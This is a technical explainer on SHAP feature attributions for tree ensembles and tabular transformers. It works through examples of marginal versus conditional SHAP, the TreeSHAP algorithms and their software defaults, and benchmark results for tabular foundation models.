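# SHAP values for gradient-boosted trees and tabular transformers: what absolute and signed summaries show, and their limits

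## What a SHAP value is

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. It compares one prediction with an average prediction and divides the difference among the model's inputs. Each input receives a positive or negative number, and the numbers add up to the difference. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases the method on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players.

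In tabular data, each row is one case, such as a loan applicant, and each column is a feature, such as age or income. A model takes a row's features and returns a number, which may be a price or a score for how likely the applicant is to default.

Gradient-boosted tree ensembles are the standard model for such data. A decision tree takes a row through a series of yes-or-no questions ("is income above 30,000?") until the row reaches a leaf, which holds a number. Boosting builds many trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The ensemble's output is a starting constant plus the sum of the numbers in the leaves the row reaches. XGBoost and LightGBM are widely used programs for building these ensembles.

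A tabular transformer is a neural network with the same basic architecture as today's language models. It turns a table's contents into vectors and passes them through attention layers, which update each vector using information from the others. Some tabular transformers are trained from scratch on a single table. Others, called tabular foundation models, are pretrained on many tables and make predictions on a new table using its training rows as context.

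Gradient-boosted trees and tabular transformers have very little in common internally. SHAP applies to both in the same way because its definition requires only a function that turns a row into a number.

### Sharing out a prediction

*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a player's value as the player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) explains how this carries over to a model, with the features as the players and the prediction as the payout. A coalition is then a subset S of the features that is treated as known, while the rest are treated as absent.

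The value function v(S) defines what a coalition S earns as the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. This is the prediction when every feature is known, and the base value, the average output from which all SHAP values are measured, when none are. For coalitions in between, most models cannot run on a row with arbitrary gaps. The usual solution is to fill the gaps with values from a row of background data, often taken from the training table, run the model on the completed row, repeat this for the other background rows and average the outputs.

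The SHAP value of feature j is then

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq \mathcal{M}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where M is the number of features, the sum runs over every coalition that lacks j, and |S| is the size of the coalition. The bracket holds the change in expected output when j becomes known on top of S. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before j. So the formula amounts to a procedure: reveal the features one at a time in a random order, write down how far the expected output moves when j's turn comes, and average over all orders. With three features, j comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third, and follows exactly one particular companion in a sixth of them. The averaging matters because in a non-linear model, or with dependent features, the size of the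 move depends on what one already knows.

Why this average and no other? Aas and colleagues list four properties that Shapley values alone satisfy together:

- Efficiency: the base value plus the SHAP values of all features equals the prediction.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition receive the same credit.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
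- Linearity: if a game is the sum of two games, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits in the two.

Other lists of axioms lead to the same formula. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry "Shapley value" has three axioms, because its version of efficiency already covers the dummy case. Lundberg and Lee replaced most of the list with a property they call consistency, which requires that a feature's SHAP value not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before, whatever else is known. Uniqueness still depends on imposing the whole set of axioms. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that for any two of symmetry, dummy and additivity (the summing half of linearity), another way of dividing the payout satisfies those two but not the third.

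The theorem also applies only after someone has chosen the value function v. It guarantees one fair division of a given game but doesn't determine which game represents the model. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in this family.

A model with M features has 2^M coalitions, and Aas and colleagues estimate that the exact sum becomes intractable beyond about ten features. In practice, people therefore use faster methods, chiefly TreeSHAP, which exploits the structure of trees, and KernelSHAP, which samples coalitions and works for any model.

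### A model with two features

For example, suppose a model has two independent features, A and B, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its output is f = A + B + 2AB, on the log-odds scale, which the next part explains. The last term is an interaction that adds 2 only when both features are 1.

The four possible rows have outputs 4, 1, 1 and 0, so the base value is their average, 1.5. If we know only that A = 1, B is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the expected output is the average of 4 and 1, which is 2.5. If we know only that A = 0, the expected output is the average of 1 and 0, which is 0.5. The expected outputs are the same if we know only B.

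For the row with A = 1 and B = 1, learning A first moves the expected output from 1.5 to 2.5, a gain of 1. Learning A second moves it from 2.5 to 4, a gain of 1.5. A's SHAP value is the average of these gains, 1.25. B has the same value by symmetry, and 1.5 + 1.25 + 1.25 = 4, as efficiency requires.

In the row with A = 1 and B = 0, the prediction is 1. Adding A first again raises the expectation by 1. Adding A second, after B = 0 has lowered the expectation to 0.5, raises it by only 0.5, so A's SHAP value is the average, 0.75. Adding B lowers the expectation by 1 when B comes first and by 1.5 when it comes second, so B's SHAP value is −1.25.

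| A | B | Prediction | SHAP value of A | SHAP value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.75 | −1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.25 | +0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

A = 1 has a SHAP value of 1.25 in one row and 0.75 in another because the other feature's value differs between the two rows. A SHAP value therefore belongs to a feature in a particular row, and A = 1 generally has no single SHAP value across rows.

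Because SHAP values are linear, we can work out each term's contribution separately. The plain term A contributes 0.5 to feature A's value whenever A = 1, since A averages 0.5. In the row (1,1), the interaction term 2AB is 1.5 above its average of 0.5, and the two features split that surplus equally, 0.75 each. In the row (1,0), the interaction term is zero, yet it still contributes +0.25 to A's value and −0.75 to B's, because A = 1 alone raises the term's expected value, while B = 0 makes the term zero. A's total in this row is +0.75, which doesn't show how much comes from A's own effect and how much from an interaction that is absent in this row.

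The credit each feature receives also depends on the background data. If the background data were the single row (0,0), the base value would be 0. In the row (1,0), A would then receive 1 and B would receive 0, because B has the same value in both rows. B's −1.25 in the table comes from comparing B = 0 with a population where B is 1 half the time.

### Log-odds and probability

If p is the probability of an event, its log-odds are log(p/(1−p)), where log is the natural logarithm. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, log-odds of 1 to 73% and log-odds of 4 to 98%. Most boosted classifiers add up their trees' outputs on this scale because the sum can be any number, while a probability must be between 0 and 1. XGBoost's documentation uses the term "margin" for this scale and shows how the formula converts the model's starting probability to it.

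Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds, p/(1−p), by a fixed factor, which is about 3.5 for an increase of 1.25. The resulting change in probability depends on the starting point, as *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) notes for logistic models generally. In the row (1,1), both features have a SHAP value of 1.25. Starting from the base value of 1.5, or 81.8%, the first 1.25 raises the probability to 94.0%, a gain of 12 percentage points. The second raises it to 98.2%, a gain of 4 points. Starting from 50%, the same 1.25 would add 28 points. So even an exact SHAP value on the log-odds scale does not justify a sentence like "income raised this applicant's risk by 12 percentage points".

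Contributions in probability can be computed by defining v on the probability scale and recalculating the SHAP values. This changes the explanation itself, not only its units. In the example, A = 1 now receives 0.123 when B = 1 and 0.118 when B = 0. These credits are almost equal, whereas in log-odds they were 1.25 and 0.75. The interaction nearly vanishes because the curve from log-odds to probability flattens where the bonus of 2 applies. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows a related effect in a real model, where the order of the most important features changed between the two scales.

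Converting the base value of 1.5 from log-odds to a probability gives 81.8%, but the average predicted probability over the four rows is 73.6%. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes the general point for lending models that the log-odds of an average probability need not equal the average of the log-odds.

Both scales are valid. The SHAP documentation page *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* describes the margin as the better scale for adding and subtracting, but probability is the scale most audiences understand. An axis labeled only "SHAP value" doesn't show which scale was used.

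### Marginal and conditional SHAP

In the example A and B were independent, so knowing one gave no information about the other. Columns in real tables overlap: income goes with age, and weight goes with waist size. One then has to decide whether the known features should influence the values that fill in for the absent ones. Marginal SHAP, which software calls interventional, draws the absent features from the background data regardless of the known ones. Conditional SHAP, also called observational, draws them from their distribution given the known ones:

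$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Here x_S stands for the known values in the row and the barred S for the absent features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the simplest case in which the two differ. The feature x1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x2 is a copy of x1. The model is f = x1, which ignores x2, and its base value is 0.5. In the row (1,1) the prediction is 1, so the SHAP values of the two features must sum to 0.5.

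Under marginal SHAP, learning that x2 = 1 doesn't change the expected output, because the model ignores x2 and x1 still averages one half over the background data. All of the 0.5 is therefore credited to x1. Under conditional SHAP, learning that x2 = 1 also tells us that x1 = 1, so the expected output rises to 1. The full 0.5 is credited to whichever column comes first, and the other gets 0. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 0.25.

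The conditional version gives credit to a column the model does not use, but this does not break the dummy property. Janzing and colleagues explain that the property concerns v, and under the conditional v the copy does add something to a coalition. One can still object that people care about the model and not about v. When the columns overlap less, the effect is the same but smaller. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) derives it for a linear model of two standardised features with correlation ρ. If the model ignores the first feature and gives the second a coefficient β, the first feature's SHAP value is still ρβ/2 times the feature's own value.

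Kumar and colleagues show that adding a copy of one column can also change the SHAP values of other columns. Suppose the data for the A-and-B model gains a third column, C, that always equals B and that the model does not use. For the row (1,1), conditional SHAP now assigns 1.33 to A, up from 1.25, and 0.58 each to B and C (1.17 in total), even though the model's predictions are unchanged. Marginal SHAP still assigns 1.25 each to A and B, and assigns zero to C.

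The disagreement over which version is right began with the paper that introduced SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional expectation, then assumed that features are independent to make the computation feasible. In practice, this assumption yields the marginal version. Aas and colleagues regarded that as an error and extended KernelSHAP to dependent features. Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal version is the right definition.

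Their argument is causal. They separate a person's real attributes from the numbers fed into the program. Real attributes such as age and income may influence each other in ways nobody has worked out, but the only causal fact that matters inside the program is that the inputs determine the output. To find the effect of one input, one sets it and lets the other inputs vary as they usually do, which gives exactly the marginal average. Rozenfeld adds that, with two correlated features, conditional SHAP equals the average of the values under two causal assumptions, one that the first feature drives the second and the other that the second drives the first, though neither need be true. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional SHAP mistakes correlation for causation and is unsound.

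The argument against marginal SHAP is that it evaluates the model on made-up rows. Mixing one person's known values with another's can produce a fifteen-year-old with a driving licence. No such row appears in the training data, so the model's output there may be arbitrary. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) adds that models that agree on every row that can occur may receive different marginal explanations, because they differ on the impossible ones. With the duplicated column, for example, f = x1, f = x2 and the average of the two give identical outputs on real data, but marginal SHAP credits x1 for the first, x2 for the second, and both equally for the third. Conditional SHAP gives all three the same explanation.

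Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data. Its marginal SHAP value for sex, aggregated over the data, was zero, while conditional SHAP explained the two networks similarly. The zero accurately describes the function, whose output no longer changes when sex alone is changed, but it would be badly misleading as evidence that the network had stopped treating men and women differently.

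*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), co-written by the two researchers who introduced SHAP, proposes choosing between marginal and conditional SHAP based on the purpose of the explanation. Marginal SHAP is "true to the model" because it credits only the features the model uses, while conditional SHAP is "true to the data" because it credits any feature that carries the information, even one the model doesn't use. The paper illustrates each with an experiment.

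The first experiment used a logistic regression trained on loans from the lending site LendingClub. Hypothetical applicants set as many as ten of their features to the average, in the order of their SHAP values. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted log-odds of default far more than following the conditional one. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the feature is set to the average. The experiment still makes a practical point, since an applicant gains nothing by changing a feature the model doesn't use.

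For the second, Chen and colleagues took real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes, out of 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and ranked the genes by the average size of their SHAP values. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes at each position in the list than marginal SHAP did. But marginal SHAP did about as well when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that itself spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours. At least for linear models, then, choosing a different model can provide part of what conditional SHAP offers.

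Choosing between the versions by purpose seems right but incomplete, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as "a source of controversy". One reason is that each version has a problem that remains even when the purpose is clear, and Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. Marginal SHAP depends on how the model behaves on rows that cannot exist. Conditional SHAP needs the distribution of the absent features for every possible coalition, which means building more models of the data, each with its own errors. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), this requirement had also hindered the development of valid confidence intervals for conditional SHAP, which the paper aims to provide.

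Some proposals fall between the two main versions. *RelShap* (2026) deals with columns computed from other columns in the table, such as age from date of birth. It follows the known rule from the source column to the computed one. In the paper's linear example, half of the credit that marginal SHAP gives the computed column moves to its source. The two main versions coincide only when the features are independent, which is rare in the tables people want to explain. Sarpong and Commey therefore ask authors to report the value function and the reference along with the attributions.

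## How SHAP values are computed for tree ensembles

For a table with 30 features, the SHAP formula uses 2^30 coalitions of features, about a billion. With 100 background rows, explaining a single prediction directly from the formula would take more than 100 billion model runs.

The TreeSHAP algorithms avoid this for tree ensembles. Scott Lundberg and colleagues published the path-dependent version in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) and added the interventional version in *From local explanations to global understanding with explainable AI for trees* (2020). The 2020 paper gave no proof that the interventional version works. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) provides one, and the explanation of that version below follows the 2022 paper.

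Both versions rely on the linearity of SHAP values. An ensemble's output is a sum over trees, so a feature's SHAP value is the sum of its SHAP values in the individual trees. Each tree's output is likewise a sum over its leaves, because a row reaches exactly one leaf, which contributes its value while the others contribute zero. Both versions can therefore compute SHAP values for each leaf separately and add them up.

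In a tree of depth 6, the path to a leaf has at most six splits, so at most six features determine whether a row reaches that leaf. Every other feature is a dummy for the leaf, which therefore contributes nothing to that feature's SHAP value. For a table with 30 features, this reduces the number of coalitions to consider for each leaf from about a billion to at most 64. In *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) found that even a whole tree in XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost models usually splits on only some of the table's columns.

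### The interventional version, one background row at a time

Interventional TreeSHAP computes marginal SHAP. It compares the explained row x with one background row z, repeats this for every background row and averages the results. For a given z, each coalition corresponds to a single hybrid row, with x's values for the features in the coalition and z's values for the rest. For a leaf of value v, the algorithm then only needs to determine which hybrid rows reach it.

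A hybrid reaches that leaf only if it satisfies the condition at every split on the path. If x and z both satisfy the condition at a split, it makes no difference there which row the feature comes from. If neither does, no hybrid can reach the leaf, so the leaf contributes nothing. If only one row does, the hybrid must take the feature from that row. A tree may split on the same feature more than once, and if one split requires the feature from x and another requires it from z, the leaf is again out of reach. Otherwise, if a features have to come from x and b features from z, exactly one coalition of these a + b features leads to the leaf.

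Now start from z and switch the features to x's values one by one, in a random order. The hybrid arrives at the leaf, and the output rises by v, when the last of the a features switches, provided that none of the b features has switched yet. A particular one of the a features causes this rise if the other a − 1 come before it and all b come after it, which happens in (a−1)! b! of the (a+b)! orders. The output falls by v again when the first of the b features switches after all a have done so. The leaf therefore gives

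$$+v\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\ \text{ to each feature from } x,\qquad -v\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\ \text{ to each feature from } z.$$

If a and b are both positive, these amounts sum to zero over the features. The total is then the value of the leaf that x reaches minus the value of the leaf that z reaches, so the SHAP values for the pair sum to f(x) − f(z), as efficiency requires.

The model from the previous section, f = A + B + 2AB, can be written as a tree that splits on A and then, on both sides, on B. Its leaves hold 0, 1, 1 and 4. Take the row with A = 1 and B = 1, and compare it with the background row (0,0):

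- The leaf holding 4 needs both features from x, so a = 2 and b = 0, and each feature gets 4 × 1/2 = 2.
- The leaf for A = 1 and B = 0 holds 1 and needs A from x and B from z. A gets +0.5 and B gets −0.5.
- The leaf for A = 0 and B = 1 also holds 1, with the roles reversed. A gets −0.5 and B gets +0.5.
- The leaf holding 0 adds nothing.

Each feature has a SHAP value of 2. The row being explained and the background row (0,1) have the same value of B, so only A receives credit in this comparison. The leaf with value 4 adds 4 to A's credit, and the leaf for A = 0 and B = 1 subtracts 1. The same method applies to the other two background rows.

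| Background row (A, B) | Credit to A | Credit to B | f(x) − f(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

The averages match the SHAP values of 1.25 computed from the coalitions. For the row with A = 1 and B = 0, A's credits in the four comparisons are 1, 2, 0 and 0, which average to 0.75, as before.

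The program works down the tree from the root instead of checking each leaf separately. It keeps two lists, one of features taken from x and one of features taken from z. When x and z go to the same branch, it follows only that branch. When they go to different branches on a feature that is on neither list, it explores both, adding the feature to x's list on x's branch and to z's list on z's branch. If the feature is already on a list, it follows only the branch taken by the row that supplied the feature. Laberge and Pequignot note that the existing implementation needs computation proportional only to the number of nodes in the tree for each pair of rows.

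The computed SHAP values are exact for the background rows used, but only estimates for the population those rows were drawn from. According to Filom and colleagues, the mean squared error of these estimates typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of background rows. Halving the root mean squared error therefore takes four times as many rows and four times as much computing.

### The path-dependent version and the layout of the tree

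Path-dependent TreeSHAP uses counts, stored with the trained tree, of the training rows that passed through each node, so it needs no separate background data. To find the expected output for a coalition, the algorithm starts at the root and follows the explained row at each split on a feature in the coalition. At any other split, it takes both branches and weights each by the share of the node's training rows that went that way. The expected output is the weighted sum of the values of the leaves it reaches.

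Researchers differ on what this procedure approximates. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (Zhou, Chen and Hu, 2022) treats it as an approximation to conditional SHAP, while *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025) treats it as an approximation to marginal SHAP. Filom and colleagues show that in general it converges to neither, however large the training set. The procedure agrees with marginal SHAP if the features are independent.

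The trouble is that the counts below a node cover only the training rows that reached it. If a known feature sits above an absent one on the path, the branch weights for the absent feature already reflect the known feature's side of its split, much as conditional SHAP requires, but if the known feature sits lower down, the weights do not reflect it, as marginal SHAP requires. Zhou and colleagues state that this assumes the feature at a split is independent of the known features, given the splits above. One explanation can therefore mix the marginal and conditional rules, and the mixture depends on the order of the splits.

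Liu and colleagues give an example in which the order of a tree's splits changes a SHAP value's sign. Two features, x1 and x2, are each either low or high. Of 2,500 training rows, 500 have both features low, 1,500 have both high, 250 have only x1 low, and 250 have only x2 low. Two trees make identical predictions for every possible row, returning 10 if the features match and −5 if they don't. One tree splits on x1 and then x2, and the other splits on x2 and then x1.

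The row being explained has low values for both features. Its prediction is 10 and the base value is 7, so the two SHAP values must sum to 3. Suppose only x1 is known. In the tree that splits on x1 first, the row moves to a node where 500 of the 750 training rows have low x2, so the expected output is (500 × 10 − 250 × 5)/750 = 5. In the tree that splits on x2 first, x2 is unknown at the root, so the branches are weighted by all 2,500 training rows, of which 750 have low x2 and 1,750 have high x2. The expected output is therefore (750 × 10 − 1,750 × 5)/2,500 = −0.5.

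| | Tree with x1 at the root | Tree with x2 at the root | Marginal SHAP, either tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Expected output, x1 known | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Expected output, x2 known | −0.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Expected output, both known | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| SHAP value of x1 | +4.25 | −1.25 | +1.5 |
| SHAP value of x2 | −1.25 | +4.25 | +1.5 |

An analyst using the tree that splits on x1 first would report that x1 raised the prediction and x2 lowered it, while an analyst using the other tree would report the opposite. The two features play identical roles in the function the model computes and in the data, so any method based only on that function and the data, including conditional SHAP, would credit them equally.

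More training data would not help, because the result depends only on the proportions. Training could plausibly produce either tree. Because the data are symmetric, both choices of first split reduce the error equally, and a learning program has to break the tie arbitrarily. Filom and colleagues built an example without that symmetry, in which the two possible first splits are still almost equally good by the usual criteria. In that example, the two trees' path-dependent values disagree about which feature is more important for at least 27% of the data.

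The size of the problem varies across real ensembles. Liu and colleagues measured the importance of main effects and interactions in XGBoost models for 96 datasets. In 33 of them, the path-dependent method was off by more than 30% for at least one leading component. Zhou and colleagues propose replacing the counts with small fitted models that predict, from the known features, which branch a row would take. This addresses the independence assumption, but it requires fitting many extra models to a tree that only imitates the original one.

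### Running costs and software defaults

Let T be the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree, D the largest depth and n the number of background rows. To explain one row, the original path-dependent algorithm takes time proportional to T·L·D², and the interventional algorithm takes time proportional to T·L·n. At XGBoost's default maximum depth of 6, D² is 36, so ignoring constant factors, the interventional algorithm is slower once there are more than a few dozen background rows.

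Liu and colleagues timed the methods on an XGBoost model with 20 trees of depth 5 and seven features, using the same rows as background data and as the rows to explain. With 1,000 rows, computing marginal SHAP directly took 217 seconds, interventional TreeSHAP took 4.9 seconds and path-dependent TreeSHAP took 0.016 seconds. With 8,000 rows, direct computation took nearly four hours and interventional TreeSHAP about five minutes. Path-dependent TreeSHAP still took under a tenth of a second, because its running time depends only on the number of rows explained.

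XGBoost and LightGBM both use the path-dependent version for their built-in SHAP values, which XGBoost returns when the prediction option `pred_contribs=True` is set. The Python library shap offers both versions through TreeExplainer. According to Laberge and Pequignot, TreeExplainer uses the interventional version by default when the user supplies background data. Without background data, it uses the path-dependent version, and for XGBoost models it runs XGBoost's own code. Two analysts using shap on the same model can therefore get different kinds of SHAP values if only one of them supplies background data.

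The size of the background data is also easy to overlook. Filom and colleagues cite shap's documentation as recommending 100 to 1,000 background rows, but Liu and colleagues report that the package uses at most 100, and they had to modify it to run their timing experiment with more. They suggest computing the results with 100 background rows and again with 200 to check whether they agree.

### Faster exact algorithms

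The latest algorithms for path-dependent values replace the sum over coalitions with an integral. Each feature is revealed at an independent random time, uniform between 0 and 1, so the features appear in random order, as the definition of a SHAP value requires. If feature j is revealed at time p, each other feature has already been revealed with probability p, independently of the rest. The SHAP value of j is therefore the expected effect of revealing it at time p, averaged over all p from 0 to 1.

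For a single leaf, that expected effect is a simple product. Let R be the leaf's value times the share of training rows that reach it. For each feature k on the path, let q_k be 0 if the explained row fails a split on k. Otherwise, let q_k be 1 divided by the product of the branch shares at the splits on k. Making feature k known multiplies the leaf's contribution by q_k, so the leaf gives feature j

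$$R\,(q_j-1)\int_0^1\prod_{k\neq j}\bigl(1-p+p\,q_k\bigr)\,dp .$$

In the two-tree example, the four leaves of the tree that splits on x1 first give x1 contributions of about 5.83, −0.58, 2 and −3. They add up to 4.25, as before.

The product inside the integral is a polynomial in p, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard numerical method, can integrate it exactly from its values at a few fixed points. Exact integration requires half as many points as there are distinct features on the path, rounded up. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) found in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that eight points are enough in practice, even for trees with up to 48 distinct features on a path, because any remaining error is lost in single-precision rounding. With the number of points fixed, the work at each node no longer grows with tree depth.

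On 12 XGBoost models, the new algorithm ran 1.06 to 10.6 times as fast as the old one on an ordinary processor, with a median of 3.8. The gain was smallest for a small model that took only milliseconds with either algorithm. For an ensemble of 10,000 trees, the time to explain 1,000 rows fell from 52 seconds to under 6. The new algorithm also computed interaction values for pairs of features 3.8 to 58 times as fast in the ten cases where the old one finished within ten minutes.

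The new quadrature method also avoids a numerical problem in the original algorithm, which expands polynomials into large terms of opposite sign whose rounding errors do not cancel. In the hardest benchmark of Wettenstein and colleagues, the original algorithm became unstable beyond a tree depth of 32, and its SHAP values no longer added up to the prediction minus the base value. The quadrature method stayed accurate. Few boosted models have trees that deep, but LightGBM grows its trees leaf by leaf, which can make them deep and lopsided.

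XGBoost has used the new algorithm since version 3.3.0, according to its release notes, *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)*. Path-dependent values that shap gets from an up-to-date XGBoost therefore also come from the new algorithm. XGBoost's announcement (2026) adds that the release computes exact SHAP values for trees that predict several outputs at once, with a list of numbers in each leaf. The new algorithm computes the same path-dependent quantity as its predecessor, so in the two-tree example it would still return +4.25 for one tree and −1.25 for the other. "Exact" here means only that the program computes its own value function without sampling error.

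Other researchers arrived at the same integral independently. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that, for ordinary SHAP values, their method is algebraically equivalent to TreeGrad-Shap, another 2026 algorithm. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) applies the integral to any model that is a sum of products, where each product has one factor per feature. This class includes tree ensembles and several regression models. On path-dependent trees, QuadraSHAP evaluates the same polynomials at the same points as the other two methods.

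QuadraSHAP adds a guaranteed limit on the integration error. The user sets the largest acceptable error, and the method calculates in advance how many quadrature points will achieve it. Quadrature-TreeSHAP instead uses eight points, a choice based on experiments. The guarantee doesn't cover rounding or the error from using a limited set of background rows. For trees the benefit is modest, because a path rarely has more than a few tens of distinct features and exact integration takes little computation. The benefit is much larger for models in which every column enters each product. In a survival model with 396,065 features, allowing an error of one in a million cut the time per explanation from 311 seconds to 0.36.

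The interventional version is slow because it compares every explained row with every background row. An algorithm that Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci published in 2023 avoids this by sending all the background rows through the tree together. FastPD, the method of Liu and colleagues, works in two stages. It first records, for each leaf and each subset of the features on its path, which background rows would reach the leaf if the splits on that subset were ignored. It then uses the shares of background rows in these lists to compute the expected output for any coalition and any explained row. In the timing experiment with 8,000 rows, both methods took 1.26 seconds, compared with 295 seconds for interventional TreeSHAP. FastPD also gives the model's main effects and interactions separately, whereas a SHAP value combines them. It scales poorly with tree depth, because the number of subsets can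 double with each new feature on a path.

All nodes on the same level of a CatBoost tree use the same split condition, so the counts stored in the tree are enough to estimate marginal SHAP values from the entire training set. Filom and colleagues use this to compute the SHAP values for every leaf in advance. Explaining a new row then only requires finding its leaf in each tree and adding up the stored values.

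### Split counts and gain

Boosting libraries also offer feature importances that do not use SHAP. Split-count importance is the number of times the trees split on a feature. Gain importance is the total reduction in training error from those splits. Both describe the model as a whole and have no sign, so neither can explain a single prediction. They take little extra computation because they are by-products of training, but they can rank features in misleading ways.

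The four-row model f = A + B + 2AB, in which A and B play identical roles, shows why. Its outputs 0, 1, 1 and 4 have a total squared error of 9 around their mean. Splitting on A first reduces this to 5, so A has a gain of 4. The two splits on B below it remove the remaining 5. B therefore scores higher on both gain (5 against 4) and split count (2 against 1). If the tree had split on B first, A would have scored higher on both.

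The ranking can even move in the wrong direction when the model changes. Suppose the output is 4AB, which is 4 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise, and the tree again splits on A first. The gain is 4 for A and 8 for B. Now add 0.5 to the output whenever B = 1, so that the model relies more on B. B is now the better first split, so a program that picks the best split at each step will start with it. The gain becomes 8 for A and 6.25 for B. B's gain has fallen and now ranks below A's, although B's effect on the output has grown.

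The word "Consistent" in the title of the 2018 TreeSHAP paper refers to this failure. The average size of A's SHAP values is 1 in both models, while that of B's rises from 1 to 1.25. Since A and B are independent here, the interventional and path-dependent versions give the same values.

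## How SHAP values are computed for tabular transformers

TreeSHAP is fast because only a few features determine whether a row reaches a given leaf. A transformer's attention layers mix information from all the columns, so its output generally depends on every feature at once and doesn't split into small pieces that can be computed separately. Computing exact SHAP values for neural networks in general is #P-hard, as Fonseca and Stoyanovich note in *ExplainerPFN* (2026), so nobody knows a fast algorithm and most researchers doubt that one exists. In practice people estimate the values, and the options depend on which of two kinds of transformer they want to explain.

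### Networks trained on one table

*Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data* (2021) introduced FT-Transformer, which turns each feature of a row into a vector called a token. Each attention layer updates every token with a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. An extra token, which doesn't represent any feature, collects information from the others, and a small network turns that token's final vector into the prediction.

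*Multi-Layer Attention-Based Explainability via Transformers for Tabular Data* (Treviño Gavito, Klabjan and Utke, 2023) describes two tabular transformers, TabTransformer and SAINT. TabTransformer applies attention only to categorical features, and the numerical features enter just before the final network. SAINT uses attention between rows as well as between columns, so a row's output can depend on the other rows in its batch. SHAP needs a function of a single row, so anyone explaining SAINT has to keep those other rows fixed.

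Tabular transformers perform about as well as boosted trees. Treviño Gavito and colleagues trained one on 425,000 rows of forest data and got an F1 score (a classification measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.976, compared with 0.973 for XGBoost and 0.962 for LightGBM. According to their reading of earlier comparisons, other deep networks for tables perform similarly to boosting or slightly worse.

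### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model uses the same weights for every table. It takes the labelled training rows, called the context, together with a new row and computes the prediction in one pass. The best-known family is TabPFN from Prior Labs, which pretrains the models largely on synthetic tables generated from random causal graphs. The first TabPFN handled about 1,000 rows and 100 features. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the September 2026 version handles a million rows and 6,000 features. Competitors include TabICLv2, whose architecture Prior Labs adapted for TabPFN-3, and TabFM.

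These models have overtaken boosted trees on standard benchmarks. TabArena is a collection of 51 datasets with up to 100,000 rows. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3, without tuning, won at least 80% of its TabArena comparisons against tuned ensembles of XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost models. TabPFN-3.5 is stronger than TabPFN-3 and leads TabFM by 84 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 62% of comparisons.

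The lead is less secure when the test rows differ systematically from the training rows. BeyondArena, another benchmark, includes grouped tables, where the test rows may come from a hospital absent from the training data, and temporal tables, where they come from a later period. Tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still do best on BeyondArena's grouped, temporal and large tables. Table size explains part of this, since Prior Labs found that TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional models on grouped and temporal tables of up to 100,000 rows. Results on large tables also vary by benchmark. In Prior Labs' own test on 13 datasets with 100,000 to a million training rows, TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees that had been tuned for eight hours.

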